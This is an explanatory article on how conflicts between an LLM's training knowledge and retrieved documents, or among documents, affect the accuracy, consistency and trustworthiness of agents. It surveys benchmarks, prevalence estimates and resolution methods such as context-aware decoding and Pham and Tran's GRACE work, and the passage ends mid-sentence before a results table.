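# How unresolved knowledge conflicts affect the accuracy, consistency and trustworthiness of deployed AI agents

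## What knowledge conflicts are and where agents meet them

A knowledge conflict occurs when two sources available to an AI model support incompatible answers to the same question. The models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that learn from a vast body of text. Researchers call what a model learned in training, which is stored in its numerical weights, parametric knowledge. Everything else reaches the model as context, the text that a system supplies along with a question, such as web pages, company documents, saved notes, the output of other software and the user's own messages. Both kinds of information can be wrong, because training stops at some date and documents go out of date or contain mistakes.

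Knowledge conflicts matter especially for agents, which are models that use tools, documents or memory over several steps to answer or act for a user. An agent draws on more sources than a plain chatbot, and different people maintain those sources at different times. Researchers have linked conflicts to false answers, inconsistent answers to similar questions, and loss of trust, but they disagree about how much hallucination these conflicts explain.

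### How an agent assembles an answer

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that draws on several sources of information. A standing instruction, called the system prompt, sets the agent's task, tone and rules for using tools. The model reads the user's message and decides whether to search a single knowledge base of help articles, learning content and product documentation. A software pipeline has cut this material into short passages tagged by product, language and date. The retriever ranks candidate passages and returns the best ones with their web addresses, and the generator, the model that writes the answer, works from those passages. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A short-term memory holds the current conversation. Other agents also keep notes from earlier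 sessions or call tools that return live data, such as an order record, and each added source can disagree with the others.

LinkedIn's pipeline retires old content by running every search on the latest snapshot of the knowledge base. This keeps withdrawn pages out of the results, but an old page that nobody remembered to withdraw can still turn up. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately damages a knowledge base, models several kinds of decay: outdated values left in place after a policy change, typing and scanning errors in figures, accumulated old versions, and separate sources that state the same fact differently.

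Suppose a shop has cut its returns period from 30 days to 14. Its support agent can find both the old returns page, which gives 30 days, and the new one, which gives 14. The agent's model also learned the 30-day period in training, before the change. When a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, the correct answer is 14 days, but two of the agent's three sources give 30.

### Three types of conflict

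Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted conflicts into three types in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this division.

A **context-memory conflict** is a disagreement between the context and the model's parametric knowledge. In the shop example, the new page gives 14 days but the model learned 30. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives a real case, in which a model trained when Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services reads a page naming Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. Xu and colleagues trace this type of conflict to two main causes, the passage of time since training and misinformation in the context. The context is usually the better source when time has passed, but the model's training may be better when someone has planted a falsehood in the context, so always trusting one over the other doesn't work.

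**Inter-context conflict** occurs when pieces of context conflict with each other, as the shop's two pages do. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) offers a practical test for it, which was used to build the QACC dataset. The test answers a question from each document alone and counts the documents as conflicting if any two answers differ. This is looser than logical contradiction, because it also catches documents that only seem to contain an answer. The test works best on questions with one correct answer. In another of Liu and Roth's examples, a search for George Washington's occupation can return pages about both the president and a jazz trombonist of the same name. The test would flag those pages even though they don't contradict each other.

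**Intra-memory conflict** occurs within a model's parametric knowledge. If the training text had included both the shop's old page and a later forum post quoting 14 days, different wordings of the customer's question might produce different figures. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created this kind of conflict deliberately. They invented 2,000 people and wrote two biographies for 1,000 of them, identical except for the person's university or employer. They then continued the training of four small models on the biographies and prompted each model to complete a sentence about where a person studied or worked. For comparison, they trained twin models on one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, the older model they examined most closely, uncertainty about the next word fell through the middle layers much as it did in the twin. The two diverged at layer 40, near the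 end, where uncertainty kept falling in the twin but rose in the model trained on contradictory text. These models have between one and four billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial ones, but the experiment shows that contradictory training text can by itself leave a model uncertain between two answers.

Researchers can also look for this type of conflict in a model's outputs. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures it with semantic entropy, a score of how much a model's possible answers vary in meaning rather than wording.

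A knowledge base can also contain a conflict that never reaches the generator. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on generated company documents, includes questions where the system reports outdated information as fact if the retriever returns only the superseded document. In the shop, the generator would then read "30 days", which matches what it had learned, and would see no sign of a conflict, though a second search might have found the new page.

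### Two kinds of error

A factuality error is an answer that is false about the world, while a faithfulness error is an answer that the supplied context does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness error in which a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. Both kinds of error are hallucinations as long as the model states them as fact.

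The Ebola summary is both unfaithful to its source and false, but the two errors often occur separately. In May 2024 a deployed search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice was false, but Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that it was faithful to a page the engine had retrieved, a joke in a forum thread. A reply can also be true and contradict its source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and correctly replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would probably count this reply as a hallucination, while one who works on general questions would not.

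Liu and colleagues trace the confusion to changes in the word's meaning. "Hallucination" first described machine translations unrelated to the source text, then summaries containing anything the source did not support, even if true, and only later false statements about the world. They propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state a reference, meaning what counts as true, and a conflict policy, meaning which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under that reference and policy. In the shop example, the common policy "retrieved pages override the model's memory" is not enough, because the pages contradict each other. "30 days" is a hallucination only under a further rule, such as "the newest page in force takes precedence".

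The choice affects how to interpret published figures. Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn count a response as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that the retrieved articles do not support. On 100 past support interactions, each run several times, they report a rate below 0.1% for the full agent, against 4.8% to 6.2% for simpler versions. This is a strong result on faithfulness, but an agent that copied a 30-day limit from an outdated article would pass the same check.

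### When a conflict is unresolved

A conflict is unresolved when the system neither settles it on good grounds nor shows it to the user. What counts as good grounds depends on why the sources disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sets out an expected response for each kind of conflict. If one source is out of date, the answer should follow the newer one and may mention the older. If one source is misinformation, the answer should disregard it. If the sources hold different opinions or report different research findings, the answer should present the disagreement neutrally. If the sources only look opposed because each is right about a different case, the answer should combine them without presenting them as a disagreement.

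When the evidence does not favour either source enough, the system does better to abstain from answering. Pham and Tran decide when to abstain by scoring a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If the best candidate answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, which beats abstaining only when *q* is above 0.5. The threshold rises with the harm a mistake does. If a wrong returns date did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the agent should answer only when *q* is above 0.75.

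With both pages in front of it, the shop's agent could produce any of these outputs:

| Output | True? | Supported by the pages? | State of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 14 days." | Yes | Yes, by the new page | Resolved only if the agent had good grounds, such as the page's date |
| "You have 30 days." | No | Yes, by the old page | Unresolved |
| "You have 14 days, or 30 with a receipt." | No | No | Unresolved; the blend invents a condition |
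| "Our current page gives 14 days. An older page, now replaced, gave 30." | Yes | Yes | Settled and shown |
| "I can't confirm the period. Please ask our staff." | Makes no claim about the period | Nothing to check | Unresolved unless the agent mentions the disagreement |

The first row is easy to misread because an agent that repeats whichever passage comes first in its search results would pass a test that includes the question only once. The same agent may answer "14 days" today and "30 days" next week, after the ranking has changed.

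### Consistency, trust and reliance

An agent is consistent if it gives the same information, even in different words, whenever it is asked the same question or one that means the same. An agent that tells one customer she has 14 days to return her shoes and tells another he can return his after three weeks is inconsistent, even though the second answer doesn't state the deadline. An agent that always gives the same wrong answer, such as "30 days", is consistent but inaccurate.

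Trust is what users believe about a system's reliability, and reliance is whether they act on its answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against inferring one from the other. A customer may doubt the agent but follow its advice because she can't reach anyone else. Raees and Papangelis treat reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Someone who posts her shoes back on day 20 because of what the old page said has over-relied. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out a further difficulty for researchers who study chat logs, which record what a user typed next but mostly not what the user believed or went on to do.

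### How common conflicts are

Published rates run from about 3% to 65%, largely because the studies count different things.

For web search, QACC provides the most careful estimate of how often results conflict. Liu and colleagues took about 1,500 factual questions that an earlier project had labelled unambiguous, retrieved up to ten Google results for each, and asked trained annotators whether the results supported more than one answer. About 25% of the questions did, even though each was supposed to have a single answer. The annotation was imperfect because only one person labelled each question. When one author rechecked 50 examples, agreement beyond chance was moderate to good (kappa = 0.615).

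Context-memory conflict occurs at a comparable rate. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 1,000 questions from four standard datasets, again with Google results, and found that the retrieved text conflicted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own knowledge on 19.2% of them. The model was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the retrieved text in the other 52.6%. Since these shares total 100%, the count appears to leave out questions on which both were wrong in different ways. The rate also applies only to one model from 2024, and a model trained later would conflict with the same pages on different questions.

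Pham and Tran give a much higher figure, writing that "57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs." They credit it to *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, by Yuan and colleagues (2026), but don't report how Yuan and colleagues chose the queries or what they counted as a contradiction. Without both details, the figure can't be used as a rate for ordinary searches. Cattan and colleagues' dataset shows how much these choices matter. Their annotators flagged 297 of 458 queries, or 65%, as conflicting, but 115 of those involved complementary answers, which one person could accept together. Without them, the share drops to 40%. Even that isn't a natural rate, as Cattan and colleagues caution, because they drew the queries from collections known to provoke conflicts. Only five of the 458 queries involved misinformation, while 62 involved outdated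 information.

Conflict rates are lower when counted by fact instead of by question. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. Their software flagged 44 as possibly contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, and human checkers confirmed 23. That is 3.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points, and it is a lower bound because the software can miss contradictions. The figure is compatible with QACC's 25%, since a search gathers up to ten pages from independent sites. In the team's larger set of Wikipedia contradictions, more than half were mismatched numbers, like the shop's 14 and 30.

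There is less evidence about contradictions in a company's own documents, which are most of what a support agent reads. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looked for contradictions inside companies' own privacy policies and confirmed at least one for 15 of 123 companies (12.2%) in one collection and 42 of 115 (36.5%) in another. Both rates are lower bounds, because automatic filters kept some companies' policies from reaching the judges. The two runs also used different settings, so little can be inferred about the companies from the gap between the rates. These are rates per company, and a customer meets such a contradiction only if she asks about the point in question. None of these studies counted how often that happens in a deployed agent's live traffic.

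## When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned

A model given a wrong passage usually repeats the error, even when it could have answered correctly without the passage. Pham and Tran asked an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, who wrote *The Double Helix*, and supplied a list of facts that named Vladimir Lenin as the author. The model answered "Vladimir Lenin". When they had the model first write down what it had learned and then answer, it named James Watson.

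When the context contained a wrong answer to a question that Qwen had answered correctly without context, Qwen copied the wrong answer 72.4% of the time and gave the right one only 8.2% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older model, gave the right answer 12.0% of the time and mostly declined to answer. The prompt told both models that neither source was automatically authoritative, so they weren't simply following an instruction to trust the context.

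### Why the wrong passage usually wins

Most current language models rely on attention, which lets them draw on any earlier word in their context as they produce the next one. Attention picks out words that bear on the question but does not check whether they form a true statement. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested whether attention itself encourages copying by comparing five pairs of small models. Both models in a pair learned from the same text, but one (Pythia) used attention and the other (Mamba) kept a compressed state that it updated with each word.

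Sadi and colleagues hid a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, among unrelated true ones and then asked about it. In the largest pair of models, Pythia, which uses attention, repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items, and Mamba, which doesn't, repeated it on 566. Attention models repeated the falsehood almost as often when they knew the correct fact. The largest Mamba model could usually find a planted fact when it had no other way to answer, so an inability to read the text doesn't explain its lower rate. Each prompt began with two worked examples that asked for answers from the text alone, so a model that repeated the falsehood was following the instruction. The comparison is good evidence that the architecture matters, but it can't show how often models copy without such an instruction.

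Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied what makes a model copy an answer from the supplied text instead of using the one it remembers. They tested three models of one to two billion parameters, placing a wrong answer either in a sentence about the subject of the question or in an unrelated sentence, for example about gardening. They then used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases as a direction to add or subtract while the model ran. Shifting the activity towards the "relevant" case made the models copy wrong answers they would otherwise have ignored. Shifting it the other way brought back the remembered answer, and on one set of questions it raised Gemma2-2B's rate of true answers from almost zero to 66%.

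Farahani and colleagues found it much easier to make the models start copying from the context than to make them stop. An intervention a tenth as strong was enough to start copying, and it worked from several positions in the prompt. To restore recall, they had to intervene on the wrong answer itself, and the stronger intervention made the output less fluent. They had also instructed the models to copy from the context where possible. Even so, the experiment suggests that models respond more to relevance than to truth, since a false sentence about the right subject is just as relevant as a true one.

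A language model divides its attention among many units called heads, which earlier researchers had sorted into those that promote memory and those that promote the context. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles don't stay fixed. They examined the four heads in Gemma-2b that mattered most when the false claim was a single sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, two of the four had the opposite effect. Switching off the heads that copy from the context may therefore not work reliably.

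Combining helpful changes could also reduce their benefit. With a false paragraph in the context, disabling the three most useful heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but disabling ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model twice, recording the output of selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of it in the second. Their method can make a model rely strongly on either its memory or the context, but someone has to choose which beforehand.

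### What makes a model keep its own answer

*Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models more often gave the answer learned in training instead of the one in the prompt, partly because some small models hadn't learned the answers at all. Models such as GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name a single book's author even without a false claim in the prompt.

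Familiarity with the country also helped, but less reliably. In 17 of the 31 models, a false capital was clearly less likely to displace the true one when people often write about the country. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. These models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or the word counts used to estimate familiarity may not match their training data.

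A model is also less likely to replace its own answer with a retrieved one when it can answer the question well from memory. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored this ability from 0 to 1 for each question. The model switched to the retrieved answer about 42% of the time when the score was below 0.3, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. The gap is partly a result of training, because the researchers had trained their system to use this score.

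How a false claim is presented can matter more than all of this. In *Memory vs. Context?*, a coherent supporting passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) made all 31 models more likely to follow the claim, by a median of 19 percentage points. For the Pythia models, stating the claim twice raised the rate of following it to between 85% and 97%. Repetition is a concern for retrieval because a search can return several pages that have copied the same mistake.

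Prompt wording made the largest difference. Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital in the question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a phrase such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect, reducing reliance on memory in the Qwen3 family and increasing it in the Ministral-3 Instruct models. A model therefore has no single level of resistance to false context that one test could measure. The prompts were short and left reasoning models no room to reason, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial assistants.

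*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. The researchers selected exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models could answer. For each question, they picked the most believable wrong answer and had another model write a document defending it. After reading the document, the models chose the wrong answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the correct answer most often. On an older test with openly absurd claims, the models mostly kept their own answers, so plausible errors seem to be more dangerous.

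### Why no fixed rule works

Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to separate what a model knows from what it reads. Its contexts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as linked statements. Each question appears with four versions of its context:

- *clean*, with the original facts, which lead to the right answer
- *broken*, with a necessary fact missing, so that the context gives no answer
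- *wrong branch*, with a wrong answer in place of the right one
- *competing*, with the right and wrong answers side by side

The question and the model stay the same across the four versions, so any change in the score comes from the context. The main results use 675 questions in all four versions. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A system that always answers and is right half the time scores 0, as does one that never answers. The best policy under this score is the commit rule given earlier, with its 50% threshold.

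Most methods don't estimate that probability directly. Their designers settle in advance whether to favour the context or the model's memory. Let *p* be the share of contexts that are right, among those that give an answer. Let S(1) be a method's score when every context is right and S(0) its score when every context is wrong. In a deployment with a mixture of the two, the method scores

S(p) = p·S(1) + (1 − p)·S(0).

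This is a straight line from S(0) to S(1). Two methods that Pham and Tran ran on Qwen show what it implies. The first is what they call the plain reader, which answers in a single step and in practice follows the context. It scored +70.5 on clean contexts and −63.9 on wrong-branch ones. The second, Astute RAG, has the model write down its own knowledge first, and it scored +40.1 and −8.4. The formula gives their scores for any mixture:

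| Share of right contexts (*p*) | Plain reader | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −63.9 | −8.4 |
| 0.25 | −30.3 | +3.7 |
| 0.50 | +3.3 | +15.9 |
| 0.75 | +36.9 | +28.0 |
| 1 | +70.5 | +40.1 |

The lines cross at *p* ≈ 0.65, where 70.5p − 63.9(1 − p) equals 40.1p − 8.4(1 − p). Astute RAG does better below that point, and the plain reader above it. An operator who chose the plain reader for a well-kept document collection would therefore have the wrong method if the share of correct answers in the collection later fell to half, and nothing in the method would reveal the change.

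An operator who knew *p* could switch methods at the crossing. The best available score would then follow one line up to 0.65 and the steeper line after it, bending upwards where they meet. Pham and Tran prove more generally that the best score achievable by someone who knows *p* is a convex curve, meaning it never bends downwards. A fixed rule's line meets this curve only where that rule is the best choice, and lies below it everywhere else. The proof assumes that deployments differ only in how often the context is right. If one collection's errors are also more believable than another's, S(0) differs too and the same line no longer applies to both.

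The pattern held for all thirteen methods they ran, none of which did well on both clean and wrong-branch contexts.

### Why disagreement doesn't show which source is right

Some methods try to improve matters by comparing the model's predictions with and without the context. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, runs the model both ways and looks at the score that each possible next word gets. It then chooses words by a combined score:

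(1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context.

Suppose a model scores "14" at 3 and "30" at 2 with the shop's new returns page in its context, and at 1 and 4 without it. With α set to 1, CAD gives "14" a score of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and "30" a score of 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so the page's answer leads by 5 instead of 1. That helps here because the page is right, but the same arithmetic would strengthen an error on the page just as much.

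A later version, AdaCAD, adjusts α during generation by setting it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of predictions. This measures how much they differ, from 0 when they are identical to about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. The method assumes that a large difference means the context contains something the model lacks. But the measure is symmetric. Suppose the correct period is 14 days. If the confidence in each answer is the same, the divergence is identical whether the page gives 14 days and the model learned 30, or the page gives 30 and the model learned 14. AdaCAD therefore sets the same α whether the page is right or wrong.

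Pham and Tran express the problem with Bayes' rule. When the two sources conflict, the odds that the context is right and the memory wrong are

When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned, the odds that the text is right rather than the model's memory are the product of two ratios. The first is how often the text is right divided by how often the memory is right. The second is the probability of the evidence if the text is right divided by its probability if the memory is right.

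If the context has been right in 60% of past conflicts and the memory in 30%, the first part gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the context. If a measure of disagreement has the same distribution whichever source is right, the second part equals 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1 however large the disagreement is. Such a measure can detect a conflict, but a rule that uses it to choose a source can't beat the best rule that ignores it. The proof doesn't cover measures that treat the two sources differently, such as the model's uncertainty about one of them.

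The data fit this closely. On wrong-branch contexts, AdaCAD's α for the first word averaged 0.345 when Llama could answer the question on its own and 0.343 when its own answer was wrong. It was somewhat higher for wrong-branch contexts than for clean ones, so it did weakly detect errors, but AdaCAD responds to a higher value by following the context more strongly. The damage is clearest on the 267 wrong-branch questions that Llama answered correctly with no context:

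| Outcome | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |
| No answer | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Right answer | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

All three methods rarely gave the right answer, and at about the same rate, but CAD and AdaCAD turned abstentions into wrong answers. With clean contexts for these questions, however, AdaCAD was right 92.8% of the time and the plain reader 81.1%, so AdaCAD is a reasonable choice where the context is almost always right. Pham and Tran ran the two decoding methods only on Llama, which is far weaker than current commercial models. They also measured the divergence on Qwen, and again it was the same when the model's own answer was right as when it was wrong.

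### Estimating the reliability of both sources

Their remedy supplies the evidence about the model's own knowledge and the estimate of *p* that the odds formula requires. It starts by asking the model for short factual notes related to the question and the supplied facts. A note can confirm a supplied fact, contradict it, add another fact or link two facts together. The system collects notes six times and counts how many runs produce each one, since a model's guesses tend to vary more between runs than the facts it has learned. For a question about the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, all six runs named Niko Tinbergen, while a false note about Tinbergen's own adviser appeared in only one.

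A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, and turns the estimate into wording such as "I am confident" or "I believe". The language model receives the question, the unedited context and these notes, and writes an answer in two parts, one for each source. In another of the wrong-branch examples, about an award John Steinbeck received, the answer attributed the Alabama Hall of Fame to the provided information and the Nobel Prize in Literature to the model's own knowledge.

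When a task needs a single answer, a second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate is right. Its training data had a right context one time in four, so the operator states a value of *p* for the actual deployment and the selector adjusts any candidate that came from the context:

new odds = old odds × [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [0.25 ÷ 0.75].

Suppose the selector gives the context's answer a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. The system would normally abstain. If the operator sets *p* to 0.75, the adjustment multiplies the odds by 9, to 6 to 1. The probability rises to 0.86, so the system answers.

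On GRACE, with *p* at 0.25 and all four context types counted equally, the system scored 45.3 on Qwen, against 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 on Llama, against 27.5. The improvement came mostly from wrong-branch contexts, where the system scored +17.9 on Qwen and the plain reader scored −63.9. On clean contexts, the system scored about six points lower than the plain reader. Pham and Tran also mixed clean and wrong-branch contexts in different proportions and set *p* to the true share each time. On Qwen, the system beat the best existing method for each mixture by about 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were clean, by 21 when half were, and by almost nothing when nearly all were. Most of the gain came from the notes, since the system scored about the same as the plain reader without them.

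The system would probably do worse in other settings than these figures suggest. Pham and Tran developed it on GRACE questions, and many of the benchmark's errors are easy to spot. For example, George Washington is the wrong answer in 101 of the 675 wrong-branch contexts. Leaving those cases out hardly changed the overall score, but Luo and colleagues' findings about plausible documents suggest that subtler errors could be much harder to catch.

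ClashEval, a set of questions about web documents, is a harder test because researchers changed details in 89% of the documents. The system scored −22.5 with Qwen, far better than the plain reader's −53.9 but level with Astute RAG. With Llama it scored −29.1, worse than the −9.5 of GenRead, which ignores the document and abstained on 62% of questions. The selector had learned from database facts and was badly overconfident about ordinary prose. It gave answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% of them were right.

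The remedy also fails when the model has little useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong about 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0 against 11.4 for the plain reader. On clean contexts for questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, the Qwen system lost 16 points because it sometimes used outdated knowledge instead of a current fact. The shop's returns period is the same kind of question. For company policies, prices and regulations, Pham and Tran recommend setting *p* to 0.9 or higher, which makes the system behave much like the plain reader.

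The operator has to find a value for *p*, and estimating it from unlabelled traffic is left to future work. Repeating the questions doesn't catch every error, since a model can produce the same false note in all six runs. The full process takes about a dozen model calls and 5.2 seconds per question on Qwen, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

### Showing the conflict to the user

A system that can't tell which source is right can still report that they disagree, but models don't do this reliably without being asked. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of answers mentioned it. Those answers were much more likely to keep the correct choice, though mentioning the conflict may not be the cause, because a model that is more confident in a fact may be more likely to do both. Gemini and the two open models often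 noted the conflict in their reasoning, which many chat products hide, and then left it out of the answer.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, whose errors users are least likely to notice on their own. The tests used no system prompt, so an instruction to report conflicts might raise these rates.

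Ye and colleagues built Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR) to make conflict handling easier to inspect. For each question, TCR calculates three numbers that represent whether the context is on topic, whether it agrees factually, and whether the model could answer from memory. It then passes them to the generator as extra learned inputs. Engineers can log these numbers, which matched human judgements of conflict fairly well (a correlation of 0.69). But Pham and Tran point out that TCR returns a single answer without showing both sources, so its transparency mainly benefits the people who run the system.

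The evidence that TCR improves answers is mixed. Ye and colleagues report that it reduced the rate at which misleading context overrides correct knowledge by 29.3 percentage points, but their results table doesn't support this as printed. The table labels lower values as better but marks the highest values as the best, and the figure for Llama-3-8B on one dataset rises from 19.5 with ordinary prompting to 61.9 with TCR. The label may be wrong. When Pham and Tran ran TCR on GRACE with Llama, it scored 17.0, below the plain reader's 27.5. They had to retrain TCR and repair faults in the released code, so their version may not match the original.

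The two-part answer from Pham and Tran shows the user the disagreement. On wrong-branch contexts, the plain reader on Qwen gave a wrong answer with no warning 69.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the new system. The correct answer appeared in the new system's output in 63.6% of cases, up from 3.4%. On Llama, unwarned errors fell less, from 26.4% to 14.1%. The system also reported a conflict for about one in eight clean contexts on Qwen, and frequent false alarms could teach users to ignore the warning. Pham and Tran didn't test whether people notice the warning or act on it.

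## When the supplied documents contradict each other

A model that reads two incompatible answers usually gives one and leaves out the other. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with invented facts, which no model could have learned in training. They hid two sentences that gave different surnames for, say, the singer of an imaginary band in a collection of real news articles, and asked 12 models for the singer's name. In collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials. In collections of about 25,000 words, it mentioned both names in 13 trials.

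The reasoning models ran at their lowest effort, and the prompt encouraged short answers by asking for "only the full name". Without that instruction, models mentioned both names more often but still missed most of the conflicts. Östling and Kurfalı also cite earlier work in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when asked to look for them. A model may therefore be able to detect a contradiction and still ignore it when answering an ordinary question.

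Language affected which name the models chose. When one of the sentences was in Russian, models tended to choose the name in the other sentence, and several models preferred text in the language of the question. But language determined the choice in fewer than 10% of cases, so other features of the passages mattered more.

A model can also merge the two answers. Cattan and colleagues give an example about the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, which began on 4 April 2017. One search result wrongly gave the release date as 30 May. A model replied that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released on May 30", citing a page for each date. The reply hid the disagreement by presenting the mistaken date as a separate event.

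### The right response depends on the conflict

Mentioning both answers suits a question on which experts disagree, but it misleads when one answer is out of date. One model, when asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, answered 258 and added that other sources put the figure above 260. A newer page gave 279, so the model had presented outdated counts as a dispute. The model made the opposite mistake when asked about the origin of the hot dog, which historians debate, and described only the Chicago-style version.

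Cattan and colleagues tested how often models respond in a way that suits the type of conflict, using their 458 queries with about nine real search results each. With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of responses were suitable. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the responses, including its own, which may have biased the scores in its favour, but it agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 100. The search results supported more than 90% of the factual sentences, so a check for faithfulness to the sources would have missed most of the unsuitable responses.

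The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the test, varied widely by type. The table gives the percentage of suitable responses under three prompts:

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the type | Model receives the true type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
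| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

On matters of opinion, the model often presented only one view or strongly favoured one. Having it name the type of conflict first doubled its score on these questions, but it did slightly worse on questions without a conflict. Giving it the true type helped least with outdated and false information, probably because the type doesn't identify which page is wrong or out of date. Models also often got the type wrong, and the most accurate one was right 65.3% of the time. *ConflictRAG* (2026), which tested a system built to detect and resolve conflicts, likewise found opinions hardest. The system answered correctly on 60.4% of opinion conflicts and 73.8% of factual ones.

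Newer models have replaced all those that Cattan and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the paper's percentages may be out of date. But the reason for treating conflicts differently doesn't depend on the model.

### Finding the right answer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, built a larger test called CONTEXTCONFLICT. It has 5,781 samples of six types, drawn from ten existing datasets. About 70% keep their original evidence, and the rest contain additions written by GPT-5. Three of the types have a correct answer:

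- *Temporal* conflicts involve statements that were true at different times. One question asks which university a researcher attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and a press release dated December 2038 celebrates his 14 years at Macquarie University. Subtracting 14 from 2038 shows that he was at Macquarie in 2030.
- *Misinformation* conflicts set true statements against false ones. In one example, a genuine finding that the drug metformin reduces lung scarring in mice appears with two invented findings that contradict it.
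- *Inferential* conflicts appear only when the reader combines several statements. Two lines of reasoning about a patient may reach different diagnoses because one contains a faulty step.

GPT-5 scored highest on temporal conflicts (68.0% correct) and misinformation (61.5%), though it may have had an advantage on misinformation because it had written some of the false evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on inferential conflicts, with only 44.3% correct. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the seven models, scored between 19.5% and 27.5% on the three types. Developers have since replaced the leading commercial models in the test, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

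Faithfulness scores again predicted correctness poorly. On the misinformation questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness score of the seven models, at 89.9%, but answered only 38.6% correctly.

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of conflict in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity, training simple classifiers on it to tell conflicting sets of passages from consistent ones. For most types of conflict, the classifiers scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did little better than chance on news articles that disagreed only through emphasis and choice of facts. The high scores are suggestive, but the researchers made the consistent sets by removing passages, so a classifier could succeed partly by detecting a shorter prompt.

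The form of a source also affects which answer a model chooses. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, set ordinary text against a knowledge graph, a database of short linked statements such as Wikidata. Their benchmark, ConflictQA, includes 802 questions that either source could answer alone. The researchers supplied two correct sources, then replaced the answer in one of them with a plausible wrong one. The prompt warned that the sources might conflict. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

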